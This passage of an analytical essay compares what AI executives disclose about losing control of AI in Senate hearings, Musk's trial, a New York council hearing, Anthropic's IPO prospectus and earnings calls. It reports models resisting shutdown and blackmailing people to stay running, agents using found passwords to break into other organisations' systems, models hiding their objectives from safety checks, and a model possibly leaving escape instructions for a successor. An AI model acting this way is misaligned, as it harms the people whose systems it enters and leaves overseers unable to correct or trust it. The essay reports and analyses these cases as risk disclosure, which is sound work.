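Altman and Amodei testified before the same committee and chairman on the same general subject, so the difference probably has more to do with the speakers than with the setting. Their fellow witnesses may also have mattered. Amodei testified beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had publicly warned that people could lose control of AI, and he would have looked evasive if he had not mentioned that risk. Altman had testified beside IBM's representative, who called AI "just a tool",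 and Marcus, who was worried mainly about unreliable systems and misinformation.

### A hearing about winning

The mood had changed by 8 May 2025, when Altman testified at Ted Cruz's *Winning the AI Race* hearing. In his opening statement, Cruz complained that President Biden's order on AI had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque", and he praised the "light touch" rules that Congress had chosen for the early internet. A witness who dwelt on danger would have sided with Cruz's opponents.

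Altman had barely mentioned danger in his written testimony, and he didn't mention it at all in his spoken opening. According to the transcript published by Lima-Strong, he said that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script, since he had covered the basics in writing. He described growing up in St Louis and staying up all night in an attic learning to program during the internet boom. He said it was no accident that the AI revolution was happening in America. "I don't want to live in Europe either," he added, after Cruz had spent several minutes attacking European regulation.

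This happened before the senators had asked Altman any questions, so their questions can't explain it. He had a few minutes to say whatever he liked to the people who write America's technology laws, and he dropped his prepared remarks to agree with the chairman. Marcus's complaint that Altman tells people what they want to hear fits this episode better than it fits anything in the 2023 transcript.

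Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI news, found almost no mention of catastrophic risk at the 2025 hearing. The opening statements support his account. Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, both treated falling behind China as the main danger. Cantwell also discussed electricity supplies and the risk that restricted chips would reach China, but not AI acting against its makers' wishes.

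Altman's answers about regulation had changed along with his tone. In 2023 he told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific safety tests before deployment. In 2025, Lima-Strong reports, he called proposals to require developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous". When asked about having a federal standards institute set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it," though he allowed that it could help. Later in the hearing he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

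Both committees asked him about much the same policy, so different questions don't explain his reversal. A new president, tougher Chinese competition and two more years of selling ChatGPT might explain it. But the reversal was about rules, and he could have turned against licensing while remaining just as afraid of losing control of AI.

An oath probably doesn't explain why Altman was franker in 2023, when Blumenthal swore him in, than in 2025, when the transcript records no oath before his statement. A witness who lies to Congress can face prosecution with or without an oath, and in 2023 Altman left loss of control out of his sworn opening statement too. He mentioned escaping models only after Kennedy insisted on specifics.

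### Musk on the witness stand

The bluntest sworn statements about losing control of AI come from a trial that was supposed to avoid the subject. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning the non-profit mission Musk had helped to fund. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers at the start that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

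On his first day of testimony, Musk told the jury that AI could make people more prosperous "but it could also kill us all", according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. He compared AI to a very clever child. Once the child grows up, he said, "you can't really control that child", and a parent can only try to instil good values beforehand. AP reported that he also said AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year.

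The analogy roughly explains how control would fail. The system outgrows its makers, so its values have to be right before that happens. Musk gave a date for superhuman AI but not for catastrophe, and he gave no probability for either. His own lawyer was questioning him for part of this testimony, and lawyers usually know what their client will say, so the statements were closer to volunteered than drawn out.

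The judge in the OpenAI trial intervened more than once to limit talk of AI's dangers. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026), citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that she cut short Musk's talk of threats to humanity with "They got it. It's enough." Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, not Musk himself, said another widely quoted line, "We could all die", to the judge and OpenAI's lawyer before the jury came in (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, 2026). The judge refused to allow such statements in front of the jurors and said she suspected that plenty of people "don't want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

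Musk had an obvious reason to stress the danger, because the more dangerous AI is, the worse it looks to break a promise to develop it safely for everyone's benefit. He was also asking the court to remove Altman from the board of OpenAI, which competes with his own company, and a victory could have derailed its share sale. But he had argued with Zuckerberg about superintelligence at a private dinner years before the lawsuit. Testifying under oath seems to have drawn out nothing new, since he has been saying similar things on television for a decade.

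The trial tested Musk's motives in a way the Senate hearings had not tested Altman's. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk had disclosed that he was starting an AI company when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The nearest equivalent at the 2023 hearing was Kennedy's question about whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". This was true, but he didn't mention his indirect stake, an omission Marcus later criticised. Kennedy joked that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent, and didn't press him further.

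Other witnesses said less about losing control. Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour as an expert, listed the risks of discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users spiraling into psychosis. AP reports that he also said the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

A sworn deposition by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, better illustrates the value of an oath. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati testified that Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said "No." This is her account of a disagreement with a former boss, and it isn't about loss of control. But the lawyer asked about a particular past conversation,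 and documents or other witnesses could contradict her if she lied.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was not ruling on his warnings, since the judge had said from the start that the case was not about the danger of AI.

### Who turns up

The July 2026 break-ins gave Congress an unusually good reason to question the chief executives in public, but as of early October none appears to have testified there about the incidents.

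Altman went to Washington and met lawmakers behind closed doors. He was also due to meet Senator Mark Warner, though not at a hearing, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*. Reporters on Capitol Hill asked him whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems as well. "I mean there could be, yeah," he said, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. When they asked whether the company was looking for such cases, he said "Thank you" and moved on.

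Altman made a more direct admission about OpenAI's own models in that short exchange than anywhere in his Senate testimony, even though he wasn't under oath. The exchange's weakness is that he could end it whenever he wanted, while a senator could have asked the second question again.

In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, one of which asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of the AI companies to answer under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. As the minority party, they couldn't schedule a hearing themselves. The Senate held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, but the witnesses were outside experts.

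Five days later the New York City Council questioned the companies themselves. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to take part in late September, and that the other three agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's company didn't come even after the city subpoenaed it. Altman and Amodei had both been in New York less than two weeks earlier to address the UN Security Council.

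All four representatives testified under oath at a hearing on the risks of AI. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, became frustrated at how few direct answers she got. She concluded that no company there could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best".

One honest explanation for their silence on the number is that nobody knows it. But Amodei, Graham's chief executive, had given a public estimate a year earlier, and Graham could at least have repeated it and said what it covered. An employee who estimates the chance of catastrophe takes a bigger risk than his boss does, because the company can disown him and because the next day's papers will attribute his number to the company. That may not be why companies send staff, since chief executives are busy, a city council has less power than Congress, and someone like Graham probably knows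 more than Amodei about particular tests. But the people who had been giving the public warnings weren't there to explain them.

Former employees who testified at the same council hearing that day spoke more directly about losing control. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the previous month, said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there was a "reasonably high chance" that the industry was building an adversary more dangerous than China. They no longer had employers to embarrass, but people who leave a company over its safety record are also likely to be more worried than those who stay.

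Companies have sent executives other than their CEO to hearings before. IBM sent its privacy chief in 2023, and Microsoft sent its president, Brad Smith, rather than Nadella in 2025. Staff don't always concede less than their bosses would. In Sydney on 6 October, the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon admitted that the company had responded poorly to a breach. His admission, like Murati's answer, was about something that had already happened.

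### Oath, theme or question

| Testimony | Under oath? | Theme | Did anyone ask about catastrophe? | What the witness said about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, opening statement, 2023 | Yes | Rules for AI | No | Unnamed "serious risks" |
| Altman, after Marcus's objection, 2023 | Yes | Rules for AI | Yes, loosely | "Significant harm to the world" |
| Altman, answering Kennedy, 2023 | Yes | Rules for AI | Yes, with a demand for specifics | Models that copy themselves and escape |
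| Amodei, written testimony, 2023 | Written | Rules for AI | No | AI that becomes harder to control and might threaten humanity |
| Altman, opening statement, 2025 | None recorded | Beating China | No | Nothing |
| Musk, in court, 2026 | Yes | A broken promise to a charity | Only in general terms | AI could "kill us all", like a child nobody can control |
| Company staff, New York, 2026 | Yes | The risks of AI | Yes, for a number | No number |

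The oath explains very little of this difference. Musk was under oath when he gave his warnings, and so were the companies' witnesses when they refused to give a number. An oath makes people careful about facts that someone else could check, but most statements about losing control of AI are forecasts or descriptions of fear, which are hard to check.

The theme is a somewhat better explanation, mainly because Altman followed Cruz's lead so closely at the 2025 hearing. It fits the other cases badly. The judge in Oakland tried hard to exclude the danger of AI but still heard more about it than she wanted, while the companies said almost nothing about that danger at a New York hearing devoted to it. A theme probably matters most because it affects who is invited. Chairs invite Bengio and Russell to talk about catastrophe, and the chief executives of chip and cloud companies to talk about data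 centres.

The strongest evidence is for the effect of the questions themselves, because the 2023 hearing was close to an experiment. On the same morning and under the same oath, Altman talked about jobs when Blumenthal suggested that topic, was vague when Marcus challenged him, and described models escaping when Kennedy asked for specifics. In 2026, the reporters on Capitol Hill got their admission by asking about one concrete possibility. The questions that worked left little room to answer something else.

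The questions don't explain everything, since Amodei and Musk needed no prompting and the staff in New York didn't respond to it. One person's answers seem to vary with the questions, while differences between people depend more on what they believe, whom they work for and what they want from the occasion. Seven pieces of testimony are too few to be sure, particularly as three come from one man on one day.

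The House Democrats' question about a model leaving escape instructions for its successor would make a better test. It concerns loss of control and asks about a past event that could be checked against OpenAI's records, so an oath would have some effect. No congressional committee has yet asked Altman the question in person.

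## What share prospectuses tell investors

Three weeks after the New York hearing, Anthropic gave investors a much fuller account of how it might lose control of its models. The company was frank about what its models had already done but vague about human extinction, and it repeatedly described how each danger could hurt its business.

Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to an Associated Press article carried by KSAT. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to its risk factors.

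Page counts are a poor measure of alarm, though, because Anthropic's 93 pages also cover scarce computing power, local opposition to data centres and dependence on a few big customers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists a dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

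### Models that resist their makers

Anthropic warns that AI models could "resist shutdown" and might use blackmail to make people "preserve the model's continued operation or access", according to CBS News. Reporters disagree about whether this refers to existing models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes it as a concern about advanced future systems and reports that Anthropic is not alleging that Claude behaves this way now. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail, as does NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

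Mills and NDTV are probably right, because Anthropic had already published such a result in 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model used blackmail in 84 per cent of runs in a test similar to the one with a fictional company's email.

Anthropic worded the passage carefully. *Anthropic IPO Warns Its AI Could Blackmail People* quotes a fuller version, which refers to "outputs that could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative". Anthropic concedes what a model wrote but leaves open whether the model was trying to coerce anyone. That wording would suit a lawyer, but it would also suit a cautious scientist, because researchers don't agree on what a model's intentions are or whether it has any.

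Anthropic also describes agents that work alone for hours or days. They could change code, delete data, break into other systems or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible", according to NDTV. This comes close to loss of control in the strict sense, because the people responsible would act too late to stop the system. They might still be able to reverse some of the damage.

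Some of this had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

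That reassurance is narrower than it seems. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers to finish its assigned task has still departed from what its developers intended, so it is misaligned even if it had no further goal. Anthropic had offered Congress a similar defence in a letter, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

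### AI that builds AI

Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work" or "result in models operating outside of our intended controls".

Anthropic warns that flaws passed from a model to the successors it helps build could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. For example, a model with a hidden tendency to cover up its mistakes might write tests that miss the same tendency in its successor, which would then help build and test a third model.

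Anthropic reports that its models have got better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A model that recognises a test and behaves well only until it ends would also make alignment harder to measure. Mills also points out that models may do more work on their own than human reviewers can monitor, and may gain capabilities faster than Anthropic can develop and validate safety measures.

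Anthropic is warning investors about its own business plan. Mowshowitz describes the core of that plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Investors therefore learn that Anthropic must hand more of its research to its models to succeed, and that doing so may leave it unable to check the results.

It is hard to see how a company attracts buyers by admitting that it may become worse at telling whether its product is safe. This makes the warning an unlikely sales pitch, even if a machine that can improve itself is very attractive to own.

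### The sentence about humanity

The most widely quoted warning in the filing is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the longer version AP reports, the warning applies to advanced systems built or run without enough safeguards and oversight, especially if they are "misused, replicated, weaponized" or left to act largely on their own.

Every item on that list describes something that happens to the AI, not something the AI does. People misuse and weaponise systems and allow them autonomy, though the AI may cause what goes wrong afterwards. "Replicated" could mean that a thief copies a model or that a model copies itself. The list omits misalignment, so a reader could conclude that catastrophe comes from bad people and careless operators.

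Anthropic does name misalignment elsewhere. Nolan reports a warning that increasingly autonomous systems could, through misalignment or self-preserving behaviour, "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". But in the passages that reporters quote, Anthropic links misalignment to harm "at scale" and not to existential risk, which it links to misuse and autonomy. Investors have to make that link themselves to get the argument that Amodei spelled out in his 2023 Senate testimony.

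Anthropic is also vague about who is worried. It says concerns about catastrophe have come from "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants", as IBTimes UK quotes the filing. Readers can't tell from this sentence that Amodei is one of the people within the organisation, or whether most of the staff share the concern or only a handful do. Nolan reports Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, but she calls it the probability that AI destroys humanity. He was estimating the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, which is broader.

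### What the danger would cost shareholders

Risk factors have to explain how each danger could hurt the investment, so Anthropic quickly turns from how AI could harm people to how it could harm the company. According to AP, it warns that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". It also warns that a serious incident involving another company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Manipulative behaviour by models could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm", according to NDTV. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that Anthropic may discover a model's new abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

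The prospectus format works worst for the largest harms. Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover. That is a real financial risk if the incident does a few trillion dollars' worth of damage, but insurance would be irrelevant if it killed everyone. Mowshowitz notes, in discussing Anthropic's bonds, that bondholders would then fare no better than shareholders.

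Companies have a good reason to spend little space on extinction in a prospectus. Investors use the document to choose between these shares and other investments, and extinction would wipe out both. A break-in by one of Anthropic's models would hurt Anthropic's shareholders far more than a supermarket chain's, so it belongs in the prospectus even if it matters much less to the world than extinction does.

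Securities law requires companies to describe these risks as harm to the business, so doing so doesn't show that Anthropic's executives care only about money. It does affect what readers take away, because anyone who skims the consequences will find regulation, litigation and damage to the brand, which banks and drug companies also list.

Amodei and his co-founders used a different tone in their letter to prospective shareholders, which is part of the same filing. They wrote that something as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had founded Anthropic largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The first remark is closer to misuse than to loss of control, because it is about people using AI as a tool.

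The letter also presents the danger as a reason to invest. AP notes that Anthropic describes the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, and that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point. Anthropic tells investors that AI is dangerous, so a careful company should be the one to build it. This version of the promotion account is subtler than the idea that fear makes a product look powerful. The risk factors weaken the pitch because they describe ways the careful company could fail.

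### Extraordinary or played down?

Mills calls these disclosures the "wildest IPO risk factors in history" and an "unusually candid warning". David Hsu, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News, "This is not an ordinary technology risk."

Mowshowitz came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and mostly treats alignment as prosaic. In his view, the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

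The central sentence supports Mowshowitz's point about the passive voice. He is less convincing on alignment, because the company admits that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, which is well beyond a prosaic engineering problem. His "briefly" and The New Republic's reference to "repeated" mentions of existential risk can both be right, since a short warning can appear more than once, and Mowshowitz also complains that much of the filing is repeated many times.

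Mills and Mowshowitz differ mainly because they judge the filing by different standards. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, and by that standard its warnings are extreme, while Mowshowitz compares the filing with how dangerous he thinks AI is. To judge the effect of the setting, it is better to compare the filing with what Anthropic's own people say when they aren't selling shares.

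### Hubinger's 10 per cent

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was much blunter in September, when he replied publicly to Jacob Coxon's accusations against the AI companies and agreed with them. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, as quoted by The State of AI. He estimated the chance at above 10 per cent within the decade and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

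| | Hubinger, September 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worried? | "We" | People inside and outside the company |
| What could happen? | AI kills all humans | "Catastrophic or existential risks" |
| How likely, and by when? | Above 10 per cent, within the decade | No figure or date quoted |
| What is wrong with the safeguards? | No plan yet for superintelligence | Models may improve faster than safety measures |

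The last row matters more than the missing number. A company whose safety measures can't keep up might hire more researchers or slow down. Hubinger, though, described a problem that Anthropic doesn't yet know how to solve, however many people it hires. Both descriptions can be true, but an investor who had read only the milder one would probably be surprised by Hubinger's.

Some of the difference is easy to excuse. Hubinger was speaking for himself when he gave the estimate, and his colleagues may disagree with it. A sensible lawyer wouldn't let a company present one employee's guess about the end of the world as a finding. He was also writing about superintelligence, which Anthropic hasn't built, while a prospectus mostly describes the business as it is.

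But Amodei had also been more specific than the filing, giving a mechanism and a timeframe that falls within a new shareholder's first year. According to AP, he warned in September that an AI might be able to seize the whole internet with a swarm of agents, and that this could become possible in six to 12 months.

The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would recast existential danger as business risk. That was about half right, because the company also mentioned the danger to humanity plainly and disclosed embarrassing facts about its own models.

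### SpaceX, OpenAI and the listed companies

SpaceX's 38 pages of risk factors have to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. Among other things, the company warns that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of Grok, xAI's chatbot, could produce explicit content and misinformation and attract regulators. These risks come from Grok doing what customers ask. Musk has testified to a much graver risk, that AI could kill everyone, but a passage about two Grok features would be an unlikely place to mention it.

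OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, so outsiders cannot compare its draft prospectus with another company's. Comparing two laboratories with similar products and incidents would be the best test of how a prospectus affects what a company discloses.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already have listed shares, so they update their risk factors in annual reports. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what the world's 100 largest companies, including these three, publicly acknowledge about AI.

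The researchers studied the 100 largest companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched the companies' websites early in 2026 and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from each company. A language model checked the relevant passages against a list of 24 AI risks, and people reviewed every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

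Even by this generous standard, 32 per cent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 54 to 70). They weighted the random sample to represent the 900 smaller companies, so the estimate implies that roughly 65 per cent of them acknowledged no AI risk. Most of the 1,000 only use AI or sell something unrelated to it, so their silence is little evidence of what AI executives believe.

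The figures for companies that develop general-purpose AI are more relevant. Among these companies, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination by AI and only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. The group may be very small, since 11 and 2 companies out of 13 would give the same percentages. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because the sample included only listed companies. The percentages don't show whether Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta was among the few that mentioned misalignment.

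Most of these developers didn't mention misalignment in an annual report or any other document the reviewers collected. This is some evidence against the view that legal rules explain the difference between settings, which predicts warnings in filings even from companies whose leaders rarely give spoken warnings.

A defender of that view could reply that the law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. In January 2026, a company as large as Microsoft might honestly have thought discrimination lawsuits more likely to affect its shares than a model nobody could stop. The reviewers gathered nearly all their documents before the July break-ins, so annual reports for 2026 will be a better test. If a company that sells AI agents still doesn't mention misalignment in its report, the omission will be harder to defend.

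Saeri and colleagues caution that disclosure is an imperfect sign of which risks a company recognises. A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, or disclose a risk and do nothing about it.

### Whose words are these?

The cover of Anthropic's filing lists fourteen people to receive copies, ten of them lawyers at Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields and four from Anthropic's legal department. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how Wilson Sonsini's lawyers would handle the possibility of ending civilisation, and offered its own version as a joke.

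Amodei therefore did not write the risk factors the way he wrote his essays. But The State of AI points out that a company's officers and directors sign the document and that buyers can sue them over it. A signature is good evidence that an executive will stand behind the text, but poor evidence that he would have chosen the same words or emphasis.

How much the text reveals about the company also depends on whether a statement warns about the future or describes the past. A company can easily include a warning that something "could" happen, so the sentence about existential risk is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic seriously worries about it. But Anthropic would be taking a large legal risk if it invented or misdescribed the four models that broke into other organisations' systems. It also had strong commercial reasons to leave them out if the law allowed, so their inclusion owes little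 to the chief executive's candour. Those disclosures are among the most reliable things any AI company has published about its own loss of control, however limited.

Omissions from a prospectus reveal even less about the executive who signs it. Amodei has given a probability of disaster in an interview and on stage, so if the prospectus doesn't include one, the most likely reason is that lawyers would have removed it. Comparing his speeches with the risk factors doesn't show that he tells investors less than he tells diplomats, because a committee writes the risk factors in the prospectus he signs.

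## What investors hear on earnings calls and at share-sale events

When AI executives speak to investors, they say far less about losing control of AI than Anthropic wrote in its prospectus. Nobody warned of it on two earnings calls held just after the July 2026 break-ins. Amodei did name the danger on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, but the company had already set their sale price.

### Two calls after the break-ins

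Microsoft held its quarterly call on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident was an obvious subject for the call, since Microsoft was an early backer of OpenAI and sells its models to other businesses. None of the six analysts whose questions appear in the published transcript asked about it (Microsoft, 2026).

Karl Keirstead of UBS asked Nadella how much business might go to open and custom-built models, and how Microsoft would benefit. Nadella answered that companies should keep their data and software separate from any particular model so that they can switch models. He then brought up the Hugging Face incident himself, saying its main lesson was that "you can't depend on any one model", because a company may need several to repair the damage one has caused.

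Nadella used a case of AI agents breaking into another company to argue that customers should use more than one supplier. That advice suited Microsoft, which offers more than 11,000 models. It may also be sound for anyone cleaning up after an attack, since a model can refuse to help with work that looks like hacking, and Nadella did mention "the refusals of one model". But he didn't tell investors that the agents had done something nobody asked them to do, or discuss whether the agents Microsoft sells could do the same. Even OpenAI didn't call the agents' actions misaligned until late August.

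Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank came closest to asking about danger. He said the latest models had changed cybersecurity, and asked what this meant for Microsoft's security business and for trust in the company. Nadella described a new product in which teams of agents find and fix weaknesses in a customer's systems. He also warned that a customer who relied on one model could be "left high and dry" if that model became unavailable. He did not mention the possibility of AI acting against its owner's wishes.

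Nadella did talk about control, but he meant customers' independence from their suppliers. He wanted each firm to be "in control of their own destiny". He also promoted Agent 365, software that companies use to manage their AI agents, which had nearly 40 million agents registered two months after its launch. If frightening talk sells, a company that sells tools for supervising agents has a reason to mention rogue ones, but Nadella made the pitch without a warning.

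SpaceX held its first call as a listed company on 4 August, five days after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations. In the recording published by SpaceX (2026), eight analysts asked questions and the company read out four more from individual shareholders. The questions were about satellites, rockets, phone services, data centres and revenue.

Musk spoke for more than ten minutes before any of these questions. He promised a new version of Grok within about a week, another within a month, and a much better one by the end of the year. Later he said that, at the current rate of improvement, AI might be able to do anything digital by the end of 2027. A few months earlier he had told a jury that AI would soon be smarter than any human and could kill everyone. He gave investors a similar forecast of AI's abilities but didn't mention his fear that it could kill people.

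Musk does talk to shareholders about some dangers. He told them that rockets "desperately want to blow themselves into tiny pieces", and SpaceX's engineers have to stop them. That danger makes his company look good because SpaceX can point to hundreds of rockets that didn't explode. No AI company has yet shown that it can keep a superintelligent system under control.

| | Microsoft, 29 July 2026 | SpaceX, 4 August 2026 |
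|---|---|---|
| Analysts who asked questions | 6 | 8 |
| Questions read out for individual shareholders | 0 | 4 |
| Questions about loss of control or misaligned AI | 0 | 0 |
| Who mentioned the Hugging Face break-in | Nadella | Nobody |
| Use of the word "safety" | None | Once, about people flying on Starship |
| Risks that analysts did raise | Too many data centres, dearer hardware, cyberattacks | Delays to permits and chips, falling prices for computing power |

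The analysts' failure to ask about loss of control is partly excusable, since their job is to forecast profits. But some questions about it would have helped them do that. For example, Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, so an analyst could have asked who would pay if a customer's model used those machines to break into someone else's systems.

Analysts also raise alarming subjects when they know how to put them into a forecast. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the whole industry had built too many data centres. Nadella didn't sound offended. He replied that everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year of a financial panic that followed a railway boom, and then explained how a varied mix of customers would help Microsoft through a downturn.

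That exchange suggests Nadella might also have answered a direct question about losing control of AI. Nobody asked one, so the calls don't show whether executives avoid the subject when asked directly. Neither man warned shareholders about it in his opening remarks, although the calls came shortly after two leading laboratories had lost track of what their agents were doing. Investor-relations staff at both companies referred listeners to written risk factors at the start of the calls.

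### "Superintelligence" as a line of business

Alphabet held its call on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's first notice. Pichai (2026) opened the *Q2 2026 earnings call* with "We have exciting momentum" and then described the growth of Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses. The call is a poor test of how he handles a failure at his own company, because Google didn't confirm break-ins by its Gemini models until September.

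Earlier calls had much the same emphasis on growth and spending. Oreskovic (2024), in *Meta, Microsoft, and Google blew blinding amounts of AI smoke during earnings*, reviewed three calls from the summer of 2024 and found that the only hard numbers about AI concerned capital spending, which totaled $40.5 billion across the three companies in a quarter. Zuckerberg predicted that Meta would have the world's most used AI assistant by the end of the year, while Nadella listed customer numbers. Oreskovic was looking for evidence of revenue, so he might not have reported a remark about safety. But he complained that executives were too vague about the benefits of AI, so they may have been vague with investors about everything rather than hiding the dangers.

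Published counts of how often companies mention AI don't help here, because they include boasts and warnings alike. Reuters' *'AI' stays front-and-center on quarterly conference calls* found that someone said "AI" or "artificial intelligence" on 38 per cent of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls in January 2024, up from 34 per cent at the same point in the previous quarter's season. Counting more specific words can also mislead, as it would with "control" on Microsoft's call and "safety" on SpaceX's.

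The meaning of "superintelligence" has changed most. Altman used nearly the same term in 2015 when he warned about extinction. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta was "building personal superintelligence for everyone", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. He justified spending more on data centres by saying that Meta was building computing capacity early in case the milestones arrived sooner than expected. An early arrival would also give researchers less time to learn how to control superintelligence.

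By October 2026, SpaceX was reporting its AI business as its "superintelligence" division, and the division's quarterly revenue had risen almost tenfold to $7.56 billion, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Much of that revenue came from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and others, while SpaceX's own models lag behind theirs, according to Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). When shareholders hear that superintelligence is booming, they are therefore mostly hearing about demand for data centres.

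The rental business gives Musk one honest reason to say little about losing control of Grok on an earnings call, because Grok earns a small part of the profits. It doesn't explain why he says so little about the pace of AI. In August he told investors that he expected SpaceX's AI development to speed up dramatically, but in September he publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down. On the October call he spoke of an "inflection moment" for superintelligence, and AP's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX reports a profit* highlighted his remarks about Starship and a possible merger with Tesla. News stories about profits don't reliably show whether an analyst asked him about slowing down. A chief executive can consistently want all the laboratories to slow down together and promise his shareholders speed until they do, but shareholders would need to hear both positions to judge how long the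 speed will last.

### Anthropic's private meetings

Anthropic had no earnings calls before it listed in November 2026, so the best evidence of how it spoke to investors comes from meetings about the share sale. In September, bankers and executives, including Amodei and the finance chief, Krishna Rao, met potential buyers, mostly existing investors and people willing to invest very large sums.

In some of these meetings, Anthropic stressed the good that AI could do, including its research in biology and the possibility of curing diseases, according to three people familiar with the pitch cited by Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues. That same month, Amodei published his essay urging a slower pace and told the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI.

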